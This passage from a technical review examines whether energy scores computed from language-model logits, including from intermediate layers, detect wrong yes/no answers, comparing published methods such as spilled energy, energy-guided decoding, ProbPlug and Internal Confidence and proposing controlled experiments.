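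How well the score detects wrong answers depends heavily on where in the text it is read. In "The capital of Italy is Rome.", only "Rome" can be right or wrong. At a full stop or the start of a sentence, many continuations are plausible, and the spill can be large even in a correct answer. Minut and colleagues list these false positives as the method's main limitation, so they read the score only at the tokens of the exact answer. They found these tokens by matching text when the task had a fixed set of labels. For open questions, another language model extracted the short answer from the longer one. Reading the score only at these tokens improved AUROC by an average of about 24% for the spill and 9% for the raw logit. When an answer had several tokens, taking the lowest of their scores worked best for the spill.

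### Results on nine benchmarks

In a preliminary test, models from three families processed sums of 13-digit numbers with either the correct result or one shifted by a random amount. The spill separated correct from incorrect sums better than the raw logit did, even when the error was between 1 and 10. But the researchers inserted these errors. The spill may reflect that a model was very unlikely to generate the inserted number, whereas an overconfident error is an answer the model generated itself.

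The main test used models' errors on nine benchmarks covering trivia, mathematics, film casts, sentence pairs, film reviews and the meaning of pronouns. The table gives the average AUROC for four models. In the p(true) method, the model judges whether its own answer is true. The probes are small classifiers trained on hidden states to predict whether an answer is right.

| Model | Raw logit | p(true) | Probes | Marginalized energy | Spilled energy |
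|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.569 | 0.549 | 0.628 | 0.577 | 0.687 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.546 | 0.513 | 0.642 | 0.629 | 0.732 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.495 | 0.514 | 0.621 | 0.772 | 0.739 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.634 | 0.559 | 0.656 | 0.711 | 0.775 |

Spilled energy has the highest average for three of the four models, and marginalized energy has the highest for the fourth. Spilled energy also did better on the versions trained as assistants ("Instruct"), which is encouraging because that training tends to make answer probabilities overconfident. However, the table omits the most important baseline, the softmax probability of the chosen token. The paper's "logit confidence" is that token's raw logit, so the results do not show whether either energy score beats answer probability.

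The raw logit may also be a better detector than the table suggests. Its figures there use the highest value over the answer's tokens. For Llama 3 8B, an appendix also reports results using the lowest value, which raises AUROC from 0.569 to 0.726, above spilled energy's 0.687. So on this model, how the token values were combined mattered more than which score was used.

Minut and colleagues' conference slides give averages of 73% for spilled energy and 62% for probes, while the tables in their paper give 0.733 and 0.637. The probe figures are averages over probes trained on each of the nine benchmarks, including the one used for testing. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, probes averaged 0.86 when trained and tested on the same benchmark and 0.61 when the benchmarks differed. Spilled energy, at 0.73, falls between these. It is therefore a reasonable choice for someone without labelled answers to similar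 questions, but a probe is better if such answers are available.

Answer length may account for some of energy's success. On IMDB, where a model labels film reviews positive or negative, the results for the highest and lowest energy in an answer always add up to 1. For marginalized energy with Llama 3 8B Instruct, they are 0.856 and 0.144. This would be expected if each answer were a single token, so that the highest and lowest energy were the same number, and the analysis treated a high value as a sign of error in one case and a low value in the other. Yet on MNLI, where the model labels the relation between two sentences, both measures work with Mistral 7B, at 0.960 and 0.988. If the directions are the same as on IMDB, energy must vary more within right answers than within wrong ones, or the reverse. A difference in the number of tokens would produce this pattern, because longer answers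 tend to have higher maxima and lower minima. The paper's tables include no control for length, and length can't help detect wrong answers that are only "yes" or "no".

### Tasks with two possible answers

None of the nine benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, but three offer two possible answers. Besides IMDB, these are WinoBias, where the model decides which of two people a pronoun refers to, and Winogrande, where it chooses which of two candidates fits a sentence. For each model, the spill's AUROC was much lower on these three than on the others.

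| Model | All nine benchmarks | IMDB | WinoBias | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.687 | 0.432 | 0.521 | 0.482 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.732 | 0.477 | 0.607 | 0.551 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.739 | 0.574 | 0.506 | 0.487 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.775 | 0.598 | 0.507 | 0.490 |

Averaged over the four models, AUROC is 0.52 on the three tasks with two possible answers and 0.84 on the other six. For two Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.53 on the same three tasks. Probes trained on IMDB itself reached 0.95 or more on all four models in the table, so the models' hidden states contain information about these errors that the spill does not capture.

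With Mistral 7B Instruct, marginalized energy has an AUROC of 0.876 on HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions that require combining facts, but only 0.187 on IMDB, when the score is read in the direction that works best on average. An AUROC that far below 0.5 is strong evidence that the score is related to correctness on IMDB, but in the opposite direction. Reversing the score would give 0.813, but knowing to reverse it would require labelled reviews. With the base version of Mistral 7B, the original direction gives 0.547 on IMDB, so the relationship does not hold even across versions of one model.

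A difference between the two labels might explain this. If "positive" answers always had lower energy than "negative" ones, and the model were right more often when it answered "negative", wrong answers would tend to have lower energy. This would happen even if energy carried no information about individual reviews. Reporting AUROC separately for each label would test this.

A single "yes" or "no" answer removes the need to search for the answer token or combine several scores. The spill still requires one more step, because E_after can be computed only after the model has processed its own answer. E_after depends on the model's predictions for what follows "yes", which may be a full stop, an explanation or the end of the text. Changing the requested format could therefore shift the spill without changing the model's confidence in its answer.

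Marginalized energy needs no extra step if it is computed at the last position of the prompt, where it is the full-vocabulary energy for the answer. The slides describe it this way, but the formula in the paper's list of proposed scores computes it after the answer token. Studies that use marginalized energy should therefore state the position.

### Energy as one score among many

Other studies that include plain energy in broader comparisons are useful because the researchers are not trying to show that energy works. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 signals on five open models and seven benchmarks, two of which, BoolQ and StrategyQA, consist of yes/no questions. For each signal, they trained a linear probe to predict whether the answer was right. Energy placed 15th by average rank. Its average AUROC was 0.560, slightly below 0.572 for the top token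 probability and 0.583 for the entropy of the next-token distribution. A probe on hidden states averaged over layers and tokens reached 0.828.

A probe on the ten highest token probabilities reached 0.753. These probabilities don't depend on the overall level of the logits, so most of the information about errors in the final output on these benchmarks was still available after softmax. The comparison is slightly uneven because that probe had ten inputs and the energy probe had one. On Qwen3-8B, a small neural network improved on the linear probe for energy, so the relation between energy and correctness may be more complicated than "lower is better".

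The setup may understate how well energy detects wrong answers to yes/no questions. Srey and colleagues averaged energy over all the tokens of a response, and their prompts asked for the form "Answer: yes". The tokens of "Answer:" are nearly the same for every question, so including them dilutes the signal from the token that gives the answer. The results are also averages over all seven benchmarks. But using only the answer tokens is not always better. It made several probability-based scores much worse when Gemma 3 12B reasoned before answering StrategyQA questions. This fits the earlier observation that a model is nearly certain of its answer once it has written out its reasoning.

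Energy scores used without any training did better on long texts. Srey and colleagues had three models write about people, books, cities and other subjects, split the texts into single factual claims, and scored each claim. Averaged over eight subject areas, energy had the highest AUROC of the training-free scores on Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, but its lead over the next best score was well within the margin of error on both. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was clearly worse than entropy. For claims about landmarks, energy's AUROC was 0.10 higher than entropy's on Gemma and 0.11 lower on Llama.

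*D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used energy as a baseline for a new score computed from hidden states. Its tables allow 20 comparisons of energy with both top token probability and entropy, across five models and five benchmarks. Energy beat both in nine comparisons, seven of them on MMLU and Belebele, which test general knowledge and reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions. On mathematics and science problems, energy beat both in only two of twelve comparisons. The models usually wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the results may not apply to one-word answers.

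The table shows some of the clearest wins and losses from the two studies, measured by AUROC.

| Task and model | Energy | Top token probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven short-answer benchmarks, five models | 0.560 | 0.572 | 0.583 |
| Claims in long texts, Qwen3-8B | 0.684 | 0.668 | 0.682 |
| Claims in long texts, Gemma 3 12B | 0.627 | 0.597 | 0.606 |
| Claims in long texts, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.616 | 0.646 | 0.662 |
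| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.700 | 0.529 | 0.566 |
| Belebele, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.779 | 0.570 | 0.644 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), Qwen1.5-7B | 0.737 | 0.690 | 0.709 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 0.539 | 0.633 | 0.646 |
| University-level theorems (TheoremQA), DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 0.418 | 0.497 | 0.502 |

Even for a single model, the result depended on the task. With Llama 3.1 8B, energy was far better than the top token probability on the two multiple-choice tests but worse on claims in long texts. Energy did worst against the top token probability on a small Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length. On TheoremQA, the Qwen model's energy tended to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A developer could not have predicted these reversals from the formula, and would need labelled answers from their own model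 and task to find out whether energy helps.

Neither study combined energy with answer probability. Srey and colleagues found that adding the top token probability or entropy to other internal signals reliably improved their probes, but they did not try this with energy.

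## Does reading energy before the final layer correct overconfident answers?

Energy-guided decoding appears to be the only published method that computes energy at every layer of a model answering yes/no questions. It uses energy to choose which layer to answer from. The method made three vision-language models more accurate on average, mostly by making them answer "yes" less often. Its developers did not test whether energy separates right answers from wrong ones, so nobody yet knows whether energy from an earlier layer can identify overconfident answers.

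### Computing energy at every layer

To compute energy at layer ℓ, one takes the hidden state at the last position of the prompt after that layer, applies the model's final normalisation, multiplies by the vocabulary head, and puts the resulting logits into the energy formula:

z = W · norm(h_ℓ)

E_ℓ = −log Σ exp(z_v)

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ and W is the vocabulary head. A single run of a 32-layer model gives 32 energies per question, one per layer. Two-answer energy uses only the rows of W for "yes" and "no", so it takes almost no extra computation.

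The normalisation step matters a great deal for energy. Llama models and many others use RMSNorm, which divides the hidden state by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain:

norm(h) = g × h / rms(h)

Doubling h also doubles rms(h), so normalisation gives the same result. Energy computed after normalisation therefore depends on the hidden state's direction, not its size.

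There are several ways to turn 32 energies into one score or one answer. The simplest is to pick a single layer using questions with known answers, then use that layer for every new question. Another is to take the layer with the lowest energy for each question. A third is to average over layers, after rescaling each layer's energies to a common mean and spread so that the layers with the largest logits don't dominate. A fourth is to train a small model on several layers at once, as *ProbPlug* (2026) does with the hidden states behind a "yes" or a "no".

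Taking the lowest-energy layer makes sense only if energies from different layers are comparable, and there is no reason to expect this from ordinary training. Adding the same constant to all the final logits changes the energy but not the probabilities, so the training loss doesn't determine that constant. The loss also doesn't involve the logits of earlier layers. The tuned lens doesn't solve this, because Belrose and colleagues trained its corrections to reproduce the final layer's probabilities, which don't determine the constant either.

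### Energy-guided decoding

In *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation*, Liu, Deng and Zach (2025) tried to stop vision-language models from reporting objects that are not in an image. These models turn the image into vectors and pass them through the same layers as the question's tokens, so they arrive at "yes" or "no" in the same way as a text model. The study used three models from 2023, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2, each containing a language model with about 7 billion parameters.

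All three tend to say "yes" too often, and this bias does not depend on the image. In *Towards Reliable Deep Foundation Models*, a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the paper, Liu (2025) reports that the model answered "yes" to 83% of 3,000 questions when given no images, although only half should get a "yes". With images, the final layer also assigned higher confidence to "yes" answers than to "no" answers.

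Energy-guided decoding computes the full-vocabulary energy at every layer and takes the next token from the layer where the energy is lowest. The thesis describes this as always using the most confident layer. A poster by Liu, Deng and Zach illustrates the method with the question "Is there a floor in the image?" One layer has an energy of −28.21 and gives "yes" a probability of 0.76. Another has an energy of −33.34 and gives "no" a probability of 0.61. A third, with an energy of −10.38, produces a string of unrelated word fragments. The method uses the layer with an energy of −33.34 and answers "no".

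The log-probability is the logit plus the energy, so the logit of "no" at the chosen layer must be about 32.8, while the logit of "yes" at the other layer is about 27.9. The method chose the layer with the larger logits, even though its answer was the less probable of the two sensible ones.

The main test was POPE, a benchmark of questions like "Is there a dog in the image?" It uses 500 images from each of three collections (MSCOCO, A-OKVQA and GQA), with six questions per image. Half the questions are about objects in the image, and the other half are about absent objects chosen by one of three schemes of increasing difficulty. The random scheme picks any absent object, the popular scheme picks common ones, and the adversarial scheme picks ones that often appear alongside the objects in the image, such as a fork when there is a knife. Three models, three collections and three schemes give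 27 comparisons.

Averaged over all 27 comparisons, accuracy was 4.82 points higher than with ordinary decoding from the final layer. The average gain was 8.2 points for mPLUG-Owl2, 4.4 for LLaVA-1.5 and 1.8 for InstructBLIP. The table shows some of the comparisons, including each model's largest gain. It also gives results for *HALC*, a 2024 method that compares predictions from different parts of the image using a separate object detector.

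| Model and questions | Accuracy, final layer (%) | Accuracy, HALC (%) | Accuracy, lowest-energy layer (%) | "Yes" answers, final layer (%) | "Yes" answers, lowest-energy layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, MSCOCO random | 89.4 | 89.3 | 87.5 | 49.6 | 40.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, MSCOCO adversarial | 79.1 | 79.3 | 82.9 | 59.8 | 45.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, GQA random | 85.8 | 85.9 | 89.4 | 60.2 | 48.4 |
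| LLaVA-1.5, GQA adversarial | 69.4 | 69.5 | 79.6 | 76.6 | 58.1 |
| InstructBLIP, MSCOCO random | 90.2 | 89.7 | 86.8 | 47.0 | 38.6 |
| InstructBLIP, A-OKVQA adversarial | 71.4 | 70.3 | 76.7 | 71.2 | 57.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl2, A-OKVQA adversarial | 64.8 | 64.9 | 77.4 | 82.7 | 55.8 |

Energy-guided decoding improved LLaVA-1.5 most on the adversarial GQA questions, from 69.43% to 79.63%, and improved mPLUG-Owl2 even more on A-OKVQA. With both LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, it did worse on the random MSCOCO questions than HALC and the unmodified final layer.

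Results on the smaller benchmarks were also mixed. MME gives a model two questions about each image and scores each of its tasks out of 200. On the four tasks that Liu, Deng and Zach used, LLaVA-1.5's total rose from 532 to 642. InstructBLIP's rose from 465 to 523, although its score on questions about position fell from 77 to 57. They also kept 122 yes/no questions from MMVP, a set of image pairs that a standard image encoder confuses. Accuracy on these rose from 57.4% to 64.8% for LLaVA-1.5, or nine more right answers, and from 63.9% to 64.8% for InstructBLIP, or one more.

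Liu, Deng and Zach also had LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP generate open-ended descriptions of 500 images, which they scored with two versions of a measure called CHAIR. For LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S, the share of descriptions that mention at least one absent object, improved from 17.8% to 12.2%. But CHAIR_I, the share of all mentioned objects that are absent, got worse, rising from 5.4% to 9.4%. InstructBLIP showed the same pattern with a smaller rise in CHAIR_I. They suggest that CHAIR_I got worse because training directly supervises only the last layer. If so, the same weakness could affect yes/no answers.

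### The drop in "yes" answers

To measure bias, Liu, Deng and Zach used the yes-ratio gap, the absolute difference between the share of "yes" answers and 0.5:

gap = |(number of "yes" answers / number of questions) − 0.5|

Over the 27 POPE comparisons, energy-guided decoding reduced this gap by 8.81 points on average. The gap does not measure calibration in the usual sense, although the paper's table captions describe a lower gap as better calibration. On balanced questions, a model that answered at random with 99% confidence would have a gap near zero despite being overconfident by 49 points.

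The absolute value also doesn't show the direction of the change. The share of "yes" answers fell in all 27 comparisons, including the two where the final layer had already given slightly too few. For LLaVA-1.5 on the random MSCOCO questions, the share fell from 49.6% to 40.7%, widening the gap from 0.37 to 9.30 points.

Whether accuracy improved depended mostly on how strongly the final layer favoured "yes". In the six comparisons where 47% to 54% of its answers were "yes", the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 0.2. In the other 21, where at least 56% were "yes", accuracy rose by 1.5 to 12.6 points.

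Subtracting a constant from the logit of "yes" could produce the same pattern. It would turn the least certain "yes" answers into "no", which raises accuracy if most of those answers are wrong and lowers it otherwise. This correction requires a few hundred questions with known answers to set the constant, but no earlier layer or energy score. The paper does not include it as a baseline. Energy-guided decoding needs no labelled questions, but it cannot detect when a model is already balanced.

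A second missing baseline is always reading the second-last layer. The lowest energy was mostly at that layer, so for most questions the method just skips the last layer. This baseline might work just as well, in which case the energies would contribute nothing. The results also provide little evidence about the middle of the network, where the logit lens gives very different predictions.

### Confidence in the new answers

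Liu, Deng and Zach tested LLaVA-1.5 on adversarial questions and compared the average probability of its "yes" answers with the share of those answers that were right. The two were closer at the lowest-energy layer than at the final layer. This reduction in average overconfidence for "yes" answers is the paper's most direct evidence that an earlier layer can help.

The matching comparison for "no" answers uses the wrong quantity. The paper compares the average probability of "no" answers with specificity, the share of questions about absent objects that the model got right. Measuring calibration requires the share of "no" answers that were right, which can be very different. The table gives both shares for LLaVA-1.5, calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

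| Percentage right | GQA adversarial, final layer | GQA adversarial, lowest-energy layer | MSCOCO random, final layer | MSCOCO random, lowest-energy layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about present objects | 96.0 | 87.7 | 89.0 | 78.2 |
| Questions about absent objects (specificity) | 42.9 | 71.5 | 89.7 | 96.8 |
| "Yes" answers | 62.7 | 75.5 | 89.7 | 96.1 |
| "No" answers | 91.5 | 85.4 | 89.1 | 81.6 |

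On the adversarial GQA questions, reading the lowest-energy layer instead of the final layer raised specificity from 42.9% to 71.5%, but lowered the share of "no" answers that were right from 91.5% to 85.4%. The final layer gave few "no" answers, and the lowest-energy layer gave many more, including more wrong ones. A user who relies on a "no", for instance to rule out an obstacle, would be wrong more often with the new method.

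A match between average confidence and accuracy also does not show which individual answers are wrong, and the paper reports no AUROC for energy or for the probabilities at the new layer.

### The size of the hidden state

Interpreting an energy from an earlier layer requires knowing whether the software applied the final normalisation. Without it, the logits grow in proportion to the hidden state. For example, if a hidden state gives "yes" a logit of 6 and "no" a logit of 4, doubling it gives logits of 12 and 8. The two-answer energy drops from −6.13 to −12.02 and the probability of "yes" rises from 0.88 to 0.98, although doubling adds no evidence about the question. With normalisation, doubling the hidden state would not change the energy or the probability.

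The algorithm printed in the paper applies the vocabulary head directly to each stored hidden state and shows no normalisation. Two of the three models contain Vicuna-7B, which has the LLaMA architecture. Hugging Face's software for running LLaMA models stores the raw output of every layer except the last, whose output it stores after the final normalisation. With this software, the printed algorithm would compare 31 raw states with one normalised state.

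Energy-guided decoding appears to have no public implementation, so it is unclear whether Liu, Deng and Zach added the missing normalisation step. The paper names the HALC repository as its codebase. Omitting the step would not be unusual. DoLa, an earlier method that contrasts the final layer's predictions with an earlier layer's, has an implementation on Hugging Face that also applies the head to stored states without normalising them.

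If the step was missing, the size of the hidden states could explain why the method favoured the second-last layer. Hidden states tend to grow as successive layers add to them, so the largest raw state would usually come from the second-last layer. A larger state has lower energy as long as its largest logit is positive. The method would then have selected that layer largely because of its position in the network.

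This explanation is plausible but unproven. In *interpreting GPT*, the 2020 post that introduced the logit lens, the readout normalised the layer outputs, yet the logit of the top guess still tended to rise steadily through the layers before the last few refined it. Energy is roughly the negative of the largest logit, so it could well be lowest near the end of the network even if the size of the hidden state has no effect.

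Some of the changed answers could be a side effect of skipping the normalisation, because this also skips the learned gains that the head was trained with. Size alone can't explain the changes, since doubling both logits leaves the larger one larger, but the gains can affect which logit is larger. Suppose the head takes the logit of "yes" from the first entry of the hidden state and the logit of "no" from the second. A raw state of (4, 3) gives "yes". If the gains for the two entries are 1 and 2, the normalised entries are in the ratio 4 to 6, and the answer is "no".

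The last layer may make a large difference. Shibata, Yano and colleagues, in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, found that in many open models the hidden state changes direction only slightly in the middle layers, then turns sharply in or around the final one. The vocabulary head was trained on states after that turn, so when it is applied to the state before the turn, it may pick up evidence that the last layer would have overridden, or it may decode the state incorrectly. Either could produce a lean towards "no".

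The size of a hidden state is sometimes meaningful, though. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work by Stolfo and colleagues, who identified neurons in the final layer that regulate a model's confidence through the normalisation. A neuron can do this by adding a component to the hidden state that has almost no direct effect on the logits. This makes the state larger, so the normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink. If the size doubles, normalised logits of 6 for "yes" and 4 for "no" become 3 and 2, and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.88 to 0.73.

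In this case a larger state means lower confidence, the opposite of what a raw readout would suggest. Reading the second-last layer also misses the effect of these neurons, which act in the last layer. An earlier readout would tend to be more overconfident than the final output if the neurons usually make a model more cautious, and less overconfident if they mostly sharpen the probabilities. Studies of earlier layers should therefore report results with and without normalisation, and report the size of the hidden state as a separate score.

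### The missing test and how to run it

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested how well energy from an intermediate layer predicts whether a text model's yes/no answer is right. Later work on energy in vision-language models, such as *Latent Attention Denoising* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), also aims to reduce hallucinations during generation. Minut and colleagues tested energy as an error score, but computed it from the output logits.

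Two studies come close to testing this. *TriLens* (2026) applies the logit lens at every layer, both to the hidden state and to the separate contributions of the layer's two components, always with the final normalisation. It uses the entropy of the resulting probabilities to detect errors. But entropy depends only on the probabilities, so unlike energy, it doesn't reflect the overall level of the logits.

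*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) uses a better method. It records the probability that each earlier layer assigns to the final layer's answer and computes a separate ECE for each layer. Because the answer stays fixed, this tests whether an earlier layer gives a better measure of confidence in that answer, separately from whether it gives better answers. Energy-guided decoding combines the two questions. The same procedure would work for energy, with AUROC in place of ECE.

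Such an experiment could use several open text models, including recent ones, and yes/no questions from BoolQ and StrategyQA. Each model would answer with a single token, without reasoning first. At the last position of the prompt, the researchers would record both energies after every layer, with and without normalisation, along with the layer's logits for "yes" and "no" and the size of the hidden state. They should cover all layers because, in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026), error detectors trained on single layers of Qwen2.5-7B did best at layers 16 to 18 of 28, whereas energy-guided decoding mostly selects the second-last layer.

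Researchers should also keep the temperature fixed, since changing it has much the same effect as changing the size of the hidden state. For example, Ding and colleagues computed their final-layer energy baseline at a temperature of 0.7, which multiplies every logit by about 1.43 before the exponential.

Choosing the layer with the best AUROC and reporting that AUROC on the same questions inflates the result. With 500 questions and 100 wrong answers, the AUROC of a useless score has a standard error of about 0.03, so the best of 32 independent useless scores would reach about 0.57 on average. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the inflation would be smaller in practice, but it could still exceed the differences between energy and probability in many published comparisons. Choosing the layer on one set of questions and reporting results on another removes this inflation. Using the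 full BoolQ validation set of 3,270 questions, with a fifth of the answers wrong, would reduce the standard error to about 0.013.

The energy would have to outperform several simpler scores, not just reach an AUROC above 0.5, because outperforming each one would rule out a different explanation.

| Score to beat | What it would mean if energy from an earlier layer did no better |
|---|---|
| Final-layer answer probability | The ordinary output is already as good |
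| Final-layer energy | There is no reason to leave the final layer |
| Probability of the same answer at the same earlier layer | The layer may help, but energy does not |
| Size of the hidden state at that layer | The vocabulary head is unnecessary |
| The same energy after subtracting the mean logit | The shared level of the logits adds nothing |

Researchers would also fit a logistic regression that predicts whether an answer is right from the final answer probability, then check whether adding the earlier layer's energy improves predictions on new questions, separately for "yes" and "no" answers. To test overconfidence directly, they would repeat the analysis on answers with a final probability above 0.95. If the energy still ranked right answers above wrong ones in that group, it would help detect errors that a probability threshold misses.

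Rerunning energy-guided decoding on POPE would be even easier, as it requires only the same three models and two extra baselines. The first baseline would always take the answer from the second-last layer, with the final normalisation applied. The second would use the final layer but subtract a constant, fitted on separate images, from the logit of "yes". If either matched the published gains, the improvement would not depend on energy.

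## Do intermediate layers know about errors that the final output hides?

Intermediate layers contain some information about errors that the final output hides, but less than the usual comparisons suggest. Classifiers trained on hidden states often detect wrong answers better than the answer probability does. Much of that advantage disappears when researchers compare the classifiers with the full output instead of the answer probability alone. On BoolQ's yes/no questions, the remaining advantage was clearly above zero for only two of five models. None of these studies computed energy, but they are relevant because energy at an earlier layer is a function of the hidden state, so it can reveal an overconfident answer only if the hidden state contains some sign of the error.

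### Two claims about hidden states

It is much harder to show that hidden states add information beyond all the output scores than to show that a probe beats the answer probability.

A probe can predict errors better than the answer probability does without finding anything that the final output hides. The answer probability is a single number, while a probe has thousands of inputs and labelled answers to learn from. It might learn that a model's "yes" is less reliable than its "no", or that the model does badly on chemistry, a topic anyone could recognise from the question. It might also use information that is present in the final logits but lost when they are reduced to one probability.

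Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, give a formula that helps to separate these cases. Let P be the answer probability and τ any function that recalibrates it, such as temperature scaling. The Brier score of the recalibrated probability is then

Brier score = N + I + mean of (τ(P) − q(P))²

Here q(P) is the share of correct answers among those with probability P. The last term is the calibration error, which a better choice of τ can remove. The term I measures how much the chance of being correct varies among answers with the same P. N is the randomness that would remain even with access to every available input, including the hidden states.

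Suppose a model gives every answer a probability of 0.9 and gets 80% right, and all its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. Its Brier score is 0.17. Lowering every probability to 0.8 removes the calibration error and reduces the score to 0.16. All of the remaining 0.16 is I, because someone who could recognise when the model had confused minutes with hours would predict every error.

A probe that beats the raw answer probability may do so only by correcting that probability's calibration error. A probe that beats the recalibrated probability shows that I is above zero, so P lacks some information about errors. But I shrinks as one adds more of the output to the comparison, such as which answer the model gave, the probabilities of other tokens and the final-layer energy. Only the information that remains after adding all of these is missing from the output.

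Using energy from intermediate layers makes sense only if those layers contain information about errors that the output scores lack. Otherwise, developers could get the same information from the final layer. A probe can use any direction in the hidden state, but energy is one fixed function of it, so the information would also have to affect the level of the logits.

"Information" here means what a particular readout can extract. A model computes its hidden states from the prompt, so in the strict sense they contain nothing about the answer that the prompt does not. In practice, it matters whether a simple readout of the hidden states finds errors that a simple readout of the output misses. An error here is a wrong answer from the final layer, which is the only answer the user sees, as *Beyond the Final Layer* points out.

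### A probe on the yes/no token

*ProbPlug* is the trained readout that most closely matches the case of yes/no answers. It is a small network that uses the hidden states of all layers at the answer token to estimate whether a language model's "Yes" or "No" is right. The language model's weights stay fixed.

The network first transforms each layer's hidden state. It then computes two vectors from the result for each layer ℓ, a key k_ℓ and a value v_ℓ, and compares the keys with a learned query vector q to decide how much weight each layer gets:

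α_ℓ = softmax over layers of (q · k_ℓ / √d)

P(right) = σ(w · Σ α_ℓ v_ℓ + b)

Here d is the length of the key, w and b are learned, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The keys depend on the hidden states, so the weights can differ from question to question.

The developers trained ProbPlug on Qwen3-8B's answers to whether text messages were spam, then applied it to four other tasks, changing only the prompt. The table compares ProbPlug with the answer probability on two measures, both in percent. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are truly positive with the share of positive items that the system flags. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises the trade-off between these two shares over all thresholds.

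| Task | F1, answer probability | F1, ProbPlug | AUPRC, answer probability | AUPRC, ProbPlug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages (training task) | 88.6 | 94.8 | 92.0 | 97.6 |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 89.4 | 88.5 | 95.3 | 97.4 |
| Toxic comments | 78.9 | 81.7 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| Civil Comments | 65.9 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 58.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 94.5 | 94.7 | 97.1 | 98.7 |

AUPRC rose by 5.5 points on the training task and by 0.8 to 2.9 points on the other four. F1 fell slightly on film reviews. Combining layers seems to help, because removing the attention step lowered AUPRC by 2.4 points on spam and 1.1 on film reviews.

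These results support only the first claim, and only indirectly. The tables also list an F1 for Qwen3-8B's plain answers, so the measures appear to describe how well each system finds spam or toxic comments, rather than how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. Training on labelled messages may simply have produced a better spam filter. The developers compared ProbPlug's calibration only with that of SAPLMA, an earlier probe, and found an average ECE of 0.081 for ProbPlug and 0.098 for SAPLMA. They did not measure whether ProbPlug is less overconfident than the answer probability.

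When ProbPlug's confidence was high, most of the attention went to layers 0–5 and 30–35 of the 36, and little to those in between. The developers conclude that the intermediate layers contribute little. This is weak evidence against reading energy in the middle of the network, because attention doesn't reliably show where information is. Each layer adds to the same hidden state, so the state after layer 30 can still contain what the middle layers added.

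The weight on the first layers is also hard to interpret, and it doesn't suggest that they detect errors, since they have done little beyond encoding the current token. If ProbPlug reads the position of the answer token, these layers mostly encode whether the answer was "Yes" or "No". If it reads the position before, where the model computes its answer, they mostly encode the last token of the prompt, which is usually the same for every question in a task.

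### Combining layers without training

Internal Confidence and EAGLE resemble energy scores more closely than ProbPlug does, because they need no labelled answers and apply the vocabulary head to hidden states. But both end with a softmax over a few tokens, which removes the logits' overall level, while energy keeps it.

Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, proposed Internal Confidence to predict whether a model can answer a question before it tries. The prompt contains the question and asks the model whether it can answer accurately, "Yes" or "No". The method computes the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" at every layer, for each of the last few tokens of the prompt. It then averages these probabilities, giving the most weight to the last layer and the last token, with weights proportional to exp(−j²) at distance j from the last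 layer or token.

The table gives the average AUROC on trivia, science and school mathematics questions, where the score should separate questions that the model answers correctly from the rest.

| Model | Last layer and token only | Equal weights | Internal Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3.8B | 0.598 | 0.574 | 0.598 |
| Llama 8B | 0.555 | 0.617 | 0.642 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.671 |

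For two of the three models, averaging improved on the final readout without any training. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from earlier layers. The weighting formula puts about 72% of the weight on the last layer, 27% on the second-last and 1% on the one before, so Internal Confidence mostly combines the last two layers. It also averages over neighbouring tokens, and there is no separate result for averaging over layers alone. Averaging with equal weights includes the middle layers, and it beat the last layer on Llama and Qwen but did worse on Phi.

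Internal Confidence is also computed without the model's answer, so it can only estimate whether the model tends to get a question right, while a user wants to know whether a particular "yes" is correct. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it still performs worse than methods that score the answer itself. For Qwen on the mathematics questions, the probability of the full answer had an AUROC of 0.685, compared with 0.668 for Internal Confidence. Internal Confidence took 0.3 seconds per question instead of 25, but it would lose that advantage if the answer were a single token.

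*Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief* (Xiao, Dou and colleagues, 2025) introduces EAGLE, which shows the model its own answer and asks for a confidence score from 0 to 9. EAGLE averages the logits of the ten digits over the last few layers and applies softmax to get a probability for each digit. The confidence is the mean of the digits, weighted by these probabilities.

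EAGLE had the lowest average ECE on trivia, school mathematics and MMLU for all four models tested. For Llama 3 8B, it was 0.032, compared with 0.126 for the next best method. The gains in AUROC were smaller, ranging from 0.011 to 0.070 over the best alternative for each model. These alternatives did not include the plain answer probability.

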